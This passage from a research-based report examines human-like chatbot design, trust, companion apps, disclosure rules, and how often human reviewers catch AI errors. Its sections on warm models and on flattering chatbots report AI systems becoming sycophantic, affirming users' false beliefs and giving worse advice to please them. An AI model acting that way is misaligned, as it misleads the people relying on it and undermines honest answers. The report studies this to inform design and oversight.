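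The researchers then checked whether these behaviours affect real people. They asked 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first version averaged 4.0 and the second 3.25. The behaviours made Gemini seem more human, but the researchers changed them all at once, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

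The frequencies are less informative about ordinary use, because the opening questions were designed to draw out human-like replies, and few people ask a travel planner personal questions. Newer models have also replaced all four systems, so the method may prove more useful than the scores.

### Why people respond as if somebody were there

The effect is much older than today's models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program called ELIZA that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched the user's text for keywords, swapped pronouns and put the result into a template. If a user typed "I am worried about my brother," ELIZA could ask "Why are you worried about your brother?" without any information about brothers or worry. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to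 it in private.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "ELIZA effect" for reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. They discuss a claim by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA, but not with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that an impression isn't correct just because it lasts, and that better performance could make the illusion stronger.

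In a 2000 review, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon described a series of experiments in which people applied social rules to ordinary computers. In one, participants who had worked with a computer rated its performance higher when they answered on that same computer than on a different one, as though they did not want to be rude to it. They also denied that they would behave this way. Nass and Moon concluded that the responses were "mindless", meaning that a few social cues set off a habit before the person thought about whether it applied.

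This habit may depend on how new the technology is. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and did not find the effect, in results published in 2023. People who have used desktop computers all their lives may no longer feel the need to be polite to them. The same could happen with chatbots, but they are much better than 1990s computers at holding a conversation.

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors determine how strongly a person anthropomorphises something. The first is how readily it brings humans to mind, since people know more about humans than about any other kind of agent. The second is the need to explain and predict what it does. The third is the desire for company. A fluent chatbot strengthens the first factor for everyone. The second may lead a user to explain a sudden strange answer by supposing that the chatbot is tired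 or offended. The third varies from person to person, so the same product can be a search tool to one user and a friend to another.

### Does a human impression lead to trust?

The best experiments give only limited support for the idea that people put more trust in a system that feels human. In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of four versions of a chatbot. One version had a human name, informal language and varied response times, another showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions, a third had all of these features, and the fourth had none.

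On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants rated the most human-like version of the chatbot about 0.4 points higher than the least human-like one. They then played a trust game with real rewards, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The amounts the two groups entrusted differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out an effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations. The human-like design did lead people to send more messages.

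The results also varied by country. In Brazil, human-like design increased the trust people reported, while in Japan the version with a human name and informal style but no added warmth reduced it. These comparisons were exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country. The most human-like version had a statistically significant effect on perceived human-likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the abstract implies that the effect was universal.

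The study took place at Google Research, and its conclusion that human-like design is not inherently risky suits a company that sells chatbots. However, its data are public, and its null result on trust is unusually precise. The more important limitation is that a few minutes of chat about food gives nobody a reason to rely on the answers. Willingness to share points with a chatbot is also not the same as believing what it says about a drug dose.

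Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* that a chatbot's warmth increased users' trust, but much less than its competence did. In one half of their experiment, 58 people each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot whose warmth and competence the researchers varied. Going from the least to the most warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale and trust by 0.6. Going from the least to the most competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no detectable effect on human-likeness.

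Everyone in that experiment encountered every version, so a cold reply may have stood out because a friendly one had come just before it. In the Google study, each person encountered only one version. That is closer to most people's experience outside a laboratory, since they rarely compare warm and cold versions of the same product. The participants in Kadambi's study were also mostly students, with an average age of 21.

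### Does it lead people to rely on the answers?

Trust matters mainly because it affects what people do. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured decisions as well as attitudes. Its 407 participants read about an invented city that wanted to build flood barriers. A panel of experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and each participant decided whether to approve this. Participants then talked to an AI assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts' recommendation, and decided again.

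All the assistants used the same arguments. Some added greetings, praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, as a commercial chatbot with a memory might. The plain assistant, which did neither, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive, but an assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

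Neither feature had a detectable effect on decisions. In every group, including the one with the plain assistant, most of the people who had first approved the money rejected it after talking to the assistant. A rule against emojis and flattery would therefore have protected hardly anyone in this experiment. It is less clear whether people deferred to a machine over experts, as Yazan and colleagues suggest. They heard the assistant last, and might have changed their minds just as often if a person had given them the same arguments.

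Some human-like wording can make people more careful. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", made users less likely to agree with the answers. Critics of human-like design object to such wording because it implies a speaker with a state of mind, but it also warned people that the answer might be wrong.

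None of these experiments counted how many errors people missed because a system seemed human. Human-like cues could plausibly lead people to check less carefully, since friendly wording could add to automation bias, but there is less direct evidence for this than for the link between such cues and perceived humanity.

### Warm models make more mistakes

Warmth can also do harm by changing the content of a model's answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models on real conversations whose replies they had rewritten in a warmer style. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions.

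On medical questions, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. The increase was 8.4 points on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average across all the tests was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which describes the larger gaps and not the average.) The difference grew when the question contained something personal or wrong:

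| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |

A likely explanation is that warm language often goes with avoiding contradiction in the human writing used to train models. A friend may let a mistake pass to spare someone's feelings. If so, training a model to write like a friend could also train it to agree with users when they are wrong.

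The researchers tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length barely changed the result. The training had not damaged the models in general either, since all but the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. In the most convincing check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower.

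Companies can also make a model warmer with written instructions instead of retraining. In an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers tested this on two of the models. The instructions also tended to increase errors, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than with retraining.

These results may not apply to every friendly chatbot. The researchers used models from 2024 and trained them only for warmth, while a company could train for both warmth and accuracy. But a company could easily miss a drop in accuracy if it tests a model only before changing its personality for release, especially if none of the test questions include a user saying they are sad.

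The effects of more errors and less checking would compound. Suppose a model gets 150 of 1,000 questions wrong and its users catch 40% of the errors, so 90 get through. A warm version makes 74 more errors, in line with the average increase. If users still catch 40%, 134 errors get through. If the friendly tone also makes users less careful, so that they catch only 30%, 157 do. The catch rates are invented, but the example shows why even a small effect on checking could matter.

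Users may not object to a system that agrees with them too readily. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in *Science* that found chatbots were 49% more likely than humans, on average, to affirm a user's point of view. People who got relationship advice from a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also preferred it to more candid models, even when its advice was bad. A company that selects its models by user ratings could therefore reward this harmful flattery.

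### Telling a machine more

Evidence that social cues encourage disclosure goes back to an experiment Moon published in 2000. A computer asked people personal questions, such as what had disappointed them most in life. They gave more intimate answers if the computer first displayed information about itself, for example that its users rarely needed its full speed. People often confide in someone who has confided in them, and they seemed to do the same with the computer.

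A chatbot that claims to have been a shy child uses the same technique with much more convincing material. Kadambi and colleagues point out that people may share personal details with an AI system they consider a friend, although the information goes to a company. Moon's experiment supports the link between humanlike cues and disclosure, but it is an old laboratory study, so it cannot show how much more people tell today's companion apps because of how those apps talk.

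### Attachment and loneliness

Two randomised trials from 2025 studied the effects over several weeks. The larger, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the researchers, who were from OpenAI and MIT, registered their questions in advance and used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

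The researchers detected no significant effect of voice type or conversation type. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse results, whichever version they had. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more appealing as company, tended to be more dependent on it.

Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers assigned each participant a version of the chatbot but not an amount of use. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all was good or bad for the participants.

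For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships.

Within the Replika group, people with a stronger desire for company anthropomorphised the chatbot more, as Epley's third factor would predict. Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends, but the main measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so "greater impact" need not mean damage. Wanting company may lead people to see the chatbot as a person, which may in turn change their real relationships. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, so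 some other difference between participants could explain the pattern.

Averages from trials of this size cannot rule out rare but severe harm. Kadambi and colleagues mention a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after developing an intense relationship with a chatbot. If a product seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 people would have about a 91% chance of including no one who was harmed. Yet Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say more than a billion people use conversational AI, and one in 10,000 of them would be more than 100,000 people. Trials that mostly recruit adult volunteers are even less likely to detect a harm that mainly affects teenagers or people in crisis.

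### The case for human-like design

People generally like human-like systems. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of participants said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. Nearly everyone also already knows how to hold a conversation, so somebody who struggles with a 12-page benefits form may manage well if a system asks for the same information one question at a time.

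Some evidence suggests that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment. On four of the seven days, people felt significantly less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot than people in a control group did. The analysis included only those who completed the whole week, and they may have been the ones who enjoyed it most. People could also feel better after each conversation and still see less of their friends over a year.

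Evidence suggests that a computer lesson can teach better when it sounds a little like a person, even if it doesn't claim to have feelings. In experiments published in 2000, Roxana Moreno and Richard Mayer found that students who received a computer lesson in a conversational style, with words such as "I" and "you", applied what they had learned better than students who received the same lesson in formal language.

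Adding empathy to a chatbot does not reliably help people change their habits. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared empathetic and plain versions of a chatbot that coached people to walk more. The empathetic version looked slightly better on step counts and perceived usefulness, but week-to-week changes did not differ significantly between versions over the six weeks. Eighteen participants dropped out, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

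In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025), Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West argue that language models can now write with apparent empathy, infer a user's traits from text and hold a convincing conversation, without any real empathy or social understanding. Telling people not to anthropomorphise such systems will therefore become less and less effective. These abilities could make the systems patient tutors or tireless manipulators, and the danger grows when people cannot tell whether they are talking to a human. They ask whether developers should embrace these abilities or make their systems less humanlike, and call for action in design, use and regulation.

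Their warning about manipulation is reasonable, but the article argues from other people's research and reports no new test. The experiments described above suggest that warmth adds less to persuasion than the authors fear. In Yazan's study, the plainest assistant persuaded people most. A ban on friendly language would do little to stop a system from manipulating people through well-chosen arguments.

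Developers can also choose which human-like traits to give a system. Most of the benefits in education and ease of use come from clear, conversational language, so a chatbot can provide them without claiming a childhood, saying that it misses the user, or agreeing that the Earth is flat. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that companies already train their general-purpose models to be friendly but avoid references to a family or childhood. Companionship is the hardest case, because part of what a lonely user enjoys may be the impression that somebody cares.

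### Rules in Europe, California and China

Three recent sets of rules deal directly with systems that behave like people. The Chinese column is based on the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025, and the final wording may differ.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | California, SB 243 | China's rules on human-like interaction services |
|---|---|---|---|
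| In effect since | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Covers | AI systems meant to interact directly with people | Companion chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public |
| Notice that it is AI | By the first interaction, unless this is obvious | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | A prominent notice, with pop-ups at first use, at each new login and at signs of dependence |
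| Repeated reminders | None | At least every three hours for known minors | After two hours of continuous use |
| Other duties | None in this paragraph | A protocol for suicide and self-harm, and limits on sexual content for minors | Staff must step in during a crisis, minors need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and users must be able to leave easily |

Article 50(1) is the broadest and least demanding. It requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in that setting. Some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. The paragraph does not restrict how warm or human a system may seem, although a separate article bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

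SB 243 excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so an airline's website assistant would normally fall outside it. Operators of companion chatbots must publish their protocol for dealing with suicidal users, and from July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator to investigate, and can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

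The Chinese draft goes furthest in regulating the relationship between user and system. It prohibits providers from designing a service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. This addresses the harm more directly than a notice does, but it would be hard to enforce, because a company can say it wanted people to enjoy its product and never aimed at dependence. Detecting dependence also requires the provider to monitor users' emotional states, so protecting lonely people could mean monitoring them more closely.

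The exceptions in the European and Californian rules matter a great deal for users' attachment to AI systems. Suppose an adult subscribes to an app called "My AI Girlfriend". No reasonable person would think a human was typing the replies, so the provider could argue that neither law requires a notice. The subscriber may still become deeply attached to the app, even though he always knew it was an AI.

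The timing of reminders leaves another gap. A 15-year-old in California who talks to a companion chatbot for three and a half hours without stopping should receive a reminder. If she talks for four hours in total, with an hour before school, an hour at lunch and two hours at night, she might receive none after the initial disclosure. The reminder also depends on the operator knowing that she is a minor.

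### Does a notice change what people do?

Telling people that they are talking to a machine can have a large effect if they would otherwise believe it is human. In an experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either people or a chatbot. Revealing at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. In another 2019 study, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that bots were better than human players at persuading people to cooperate in a repeated game, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots.

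Both studies support a duty to disclose, because people clearly regard the information as relevant to their decision. They also show why a company might prefer not to disclose it. But the effect came from correcting a false belief that somebody who opens ChatGPT or Replika doesn't have.

In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, all participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, yet most still rated it as human-like, empathetic and conscious. This shows that people can respond to a system as though it had a mind even after a clear notice, but the study cannot measure how much difference the notice made, because everyone received it. The earlier evidence on AI-written policy arguments similarly showed that people can believe a label without finding the text less persuasive.

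More recent evidence suggests that statements about being an AI have some effect even on people who already know they are talking to one. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Americans rated different kinds of chatbot behaviour. They liked a chatbot less and trusted its competence less when its replies included statements about its artificial nature. Claims about its relationship with the user also reduced liking and trust, so excessive intimacy can put people off even without regulation. However, these findings are based on ratings, and users may rate a companion slightly lower but talk to it for just as long.

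Reminders may also hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. Kadambi and colleagues cite surveys in which people with close relationships to AI systems described distress when something made it obvious that the system was artificial. If a teenager has just written that the chatbot is the only one who understands her, a message that it is not real could make her feel more alone. A referral to a crisis line, which both SB 243 and the Chinese draft provide for in some form, would at least give her someone else to turn to.

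To test the three-hour rule properly, researchers would need to give regular reminders to a random half of a companion app's users, then compare the two groups' hours of use, loneliness and contact with friends after several months. Neither the four-week trial nor the Replika trial did this. For now, there is better evidence for telling people at the start that they are dealing with a machine than for reminding those who already know.

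The notice also doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. The caseworkers in the invented benefits office already knew that their drafting tool was software, so they would have learned nothing from an Article 50(1) notice. The sentence "I've double-checked the income figures" misled them. The provider could have removed it, or replaced it with one stating that nobody had compared the figures with the claimant's payslips.

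## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

In experiments, reviewers have caught between a fifth and four-fifths of an AI system's errors. The share depends largely on the kind of error and how well the reviewer knows the subject.

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flagged every output would have a hit rate of 100% without distinguishing wrong outputs from correct ones.

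### Why checking fails

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation. Engineers automate a job because people do it slowly or unreliably, then ask people to watch the machine for errors. People are especially bad at watching for something that seldom happens. Psychologists call this sustained attention vigilance, and it tends to fall as the task goes on. A caseworker who works out every benefit claim herself has to think about each one, but if she only approves a machine's letters and the last 200 were fine, she will find it hard to read the next one as though it might be wrong.

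People are also especially likely to skip an independent check when they already have a lot to think about, according to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The review covered research on aviation, medicine and the military, and explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their limited attention.

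Automation bias makes people follow bad advice and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, overlook problems that a system fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Working alone, they spotted a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI system had missed, but 39% with the system's prompts on the screen. They also looked less at these cancers when the prompts were shown, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

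Time pressure may make mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above or below 25%. This share was about the same with and without time pressure, but hurried experts ended up further from the true figure. The 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right, so the 7% does not measure how often experts accepted wrong advice.

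Errors in generated text can be especially hard to see. A wrong total in a hurriedly typed letter may come with other signs of haste, such as a misspelled name, but a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Sánchez considers it plausible that this fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

People defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor can look at that spot at once. But to check a proposed diagnosis, she has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach one herself. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped doctors more with spotting things in images than with open-ended diagnosis.

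### Working through 1,000 outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from a system that gets 5% of them wrong. She catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. The provider then improves the system so that only 1% of outputs are wrong. Because errors are rarer, she now catches only 30% of them. These rates are illustrative.

| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
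| Wrong outputs | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs she flags | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 20 | 7 |
| Correct outputs she flags, on average | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 39% | 6% |

The upgrade is still worthwhile, because 7 errors get through instead of 20, but the reviewer now contributes very little. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, finding one real error used to take about 26 minutes and now takes almost three hours. A reviewer who is wrong about 16 of her 17 flags may also become reluctant to raise another, which would lower her hit rate further.

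Her manager can't tell from the corrections alone what has happened. One would expect three corrections from 10 errors at a hit rate of 30%, from 5 errors at 60%, or from 30 errors at 10%. The manager in the invented benefits office would have seen just as few corrections if her staff had stopped looking for errors.

### A second reviewer who misses the same errors

Adding a second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers miss different errors. In the original system, with 50 errors, a reviewer who catches 60% of them misses 20. If a second reviewer has the same hit rate and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 12 of those 20, leaving 8.

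Suppose that 10 of the 50 errors involve a rule that neither reviewer knows, and that each reviewer catches three-quarters of the other 40. Each still has a hit rate of 60%, but an average of 12.5 errors get past both, including all 10 that involve the unfamiliar rule. If the two reviewers miss exactly the same 20 errors, the second catches no additional errors but will probably add false alarms. If their false alarms are unrelated, the average number of correct outputs that at least one reviewer flags rises from 47.5 with one reviewer to about 93 with two.

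People who see the same AI suggestion are likely to share some errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who corrected machine-made labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled the material from scratch. It also warns that agreement between reviewers can make the work look better than it is, because a suggestion may have biased them all in the same way.

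### Typing errors and broken rules

Beck and colleagues tested how well people find different kinds of error. They paid 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables with statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers had written these statements themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

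| What was wrong with the figure | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| A typing error, such as a wrong digit | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

People could have looked up the rules, which were at the bottom of every screen. Knowledge also mattered when the figures were correct. In one table, people could recognise the figure as correct only if they knew the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and just 21% got it right. Participants spent about 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, which suggests the wrong figures didn't look odd enough to slow them down.

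A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to correct any figure they rejected, and this extra work made them reject fewer. They missed more errors as a result, which is the finding emphasized in the abstract. But they also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others).

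People with a more negative attitude to AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This finding comes from the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI at least a week earlier. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may have done better for some other reason, such as a habit of reading more carefully.

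These catch rates come from a test in which more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. People who check a system with a 1% error rate have far less reason to stay alert.

### Experience helps, up to a point

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. They made the first 10 correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

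Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the experiment exaggerated the problem in some ways. A product that got 12 of 40 mammograms wrong would be much worse than those in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The results show that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic.

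Later studies also found that experience helps, and in one of them very experienced people seemed unaffected by the AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Some scans had a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only 7 times out of 30 when they saw the false finding. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 in both conditions. Each group had only a few people, so one or two unusually confident readers could account for much of the difference.

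People may respond this way to confident advice from any source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaces its AI tool with a senior colleague's opinion might therefore not get more independent judgements, although the colleague can answer questions.

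### Discrimination that no single case reveals

A reviewer who knows the subject well can still miss an error that becomes visible only across many decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested this for the European Commission in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

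The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In this experiment, using the fair system helped more than human oversight did, but it reduced only gender bias in the final decisions, not bias by nationality.

The team's accounts of how much people relied on the advice seem to conflict. In 2024, the EU Policy Lab, the Commission unit behind the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored" it. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed it in 55% of cases. Both could be accurate if agreement was often a coincidence, because a manager who ignores the advice when choosing between two applicants will still agree with it about half the time.

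The result may be due as much to the task as to the people. A manager who sees the system recommend a man over a woman can't tell from that one case whether the man's qualifications or his sex made the difference. As with the flagged recordings in the British English test, the problem shows only in the totals, so checking each application more carefully would not reveal it.

### Doctors and language models

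*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians checked answers from CORA, a language model system the researchers built to answer questions about skin diseases. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, then displays the relevant passages with its answer. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

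With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. The experiment had no group that reconsidered each question without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

Where a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 65%. This average conceals a very large difference:

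| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician wrong: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician right: physician did not switch | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were very good at resisting wrong answers that seemed unsupported, but poor at resisting those that seemed supported. A source passage could be about the right disease and drug without establishing that CORA's answer was correct. The physicians did look at the sources, because they had to rate every one. Although sources are supposed to make an answer easier to check, checking them led some physicians to give up a correct answer.

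The 23 cases in which CORA was wrong but seemed to have support are too few for a precise estimate. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the sources at random. CORA's wrong answers may have been more believable in the cases where the sources looked convincing, so the citations may not be the only reason reviewers missed the errors. CORA's language model, Llama-4 Scout, was weaker than others the team tested, such as GPT-5. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors, but they might be harder to spot.

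Doctors do not seem to make much use of a model's reasoning to check its answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), biased answers from a model kept physicians from improving their diagnoses, and showing them the model's reasoning did not remove this effect, but the estimates were extremely imprecise.

### When the pair does worse than the machine

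A person working with AI can do better than they would alone but still worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together did the same task.

The researchers expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures a gap between averages in standard deviations. Around 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The results varied a great deal:

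| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 |

The gain for creative tasks was not statistically significant, because only 34 of the 370 results involved such tasks, but it did differ significantly from the loss for decisions.

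Two of the tasks in the analysis used the same kind of screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI alone was more accurate. When they had to identify birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones, for example, has little basis for overruling it.

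Most of these experiments predate today's language models, but newer trials show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

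The poor average result in the 2024 analysis may partly reflect how researchers design experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind that analysis. A typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no indication of whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the papers included a version in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without that information, participants cannot learn which kinds of cases the AI handles well and which it handles badly.

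Results were somewhat better when people received such feedback. The difference was clearest in studies that also showed explanations of the AI's answers. In those studies, people working with the AI tended to do better than the better of the two alone when they got feedback (*g* = 0.30, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain), and worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.31). None of the papers assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

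Practice alone may not teach people to catch AI errors. In an experiment that its researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a system that was right. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice or to prefer a human's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperformed people overall.

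The same person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias. In the mammography experiment, radiologists did not follow correct suggestions about a fifth of the time. In the CORA experiment, physicians failed to adopt correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have fixed their mistake. They gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 cases. Physicians therefore lost more correct answers by not adopting good advice than by trusting bad advice, mainly because CORA was usually right. An uncorrected mistake and a new one may not be equally serious for a patient, particularly if the new one leads to a harmful treatment.

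Making people more suspicious may lead them to miss fewer errors but make more needless corrections, as happened with the AI sceptics in Beck and colleagues' study. This trade-off is not inevitable. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-drafted text with different prompts to think critically. The group prompted to think about assumptions had the lowest rates of both missed errors and needless corrections, although not all differences were statistically significant.

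The figures for the 1,000 outputs show how much false alarms can matter. So far, flagging an output only meant that somebody would look at it again. Now suppose the reviewer replaces every output she flags. She puts in a right answer if the original was wrong, but a wrong one if the original was right. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* her hit rate and *f* her false-alarm rate, her changes reduce the number of errors only if:

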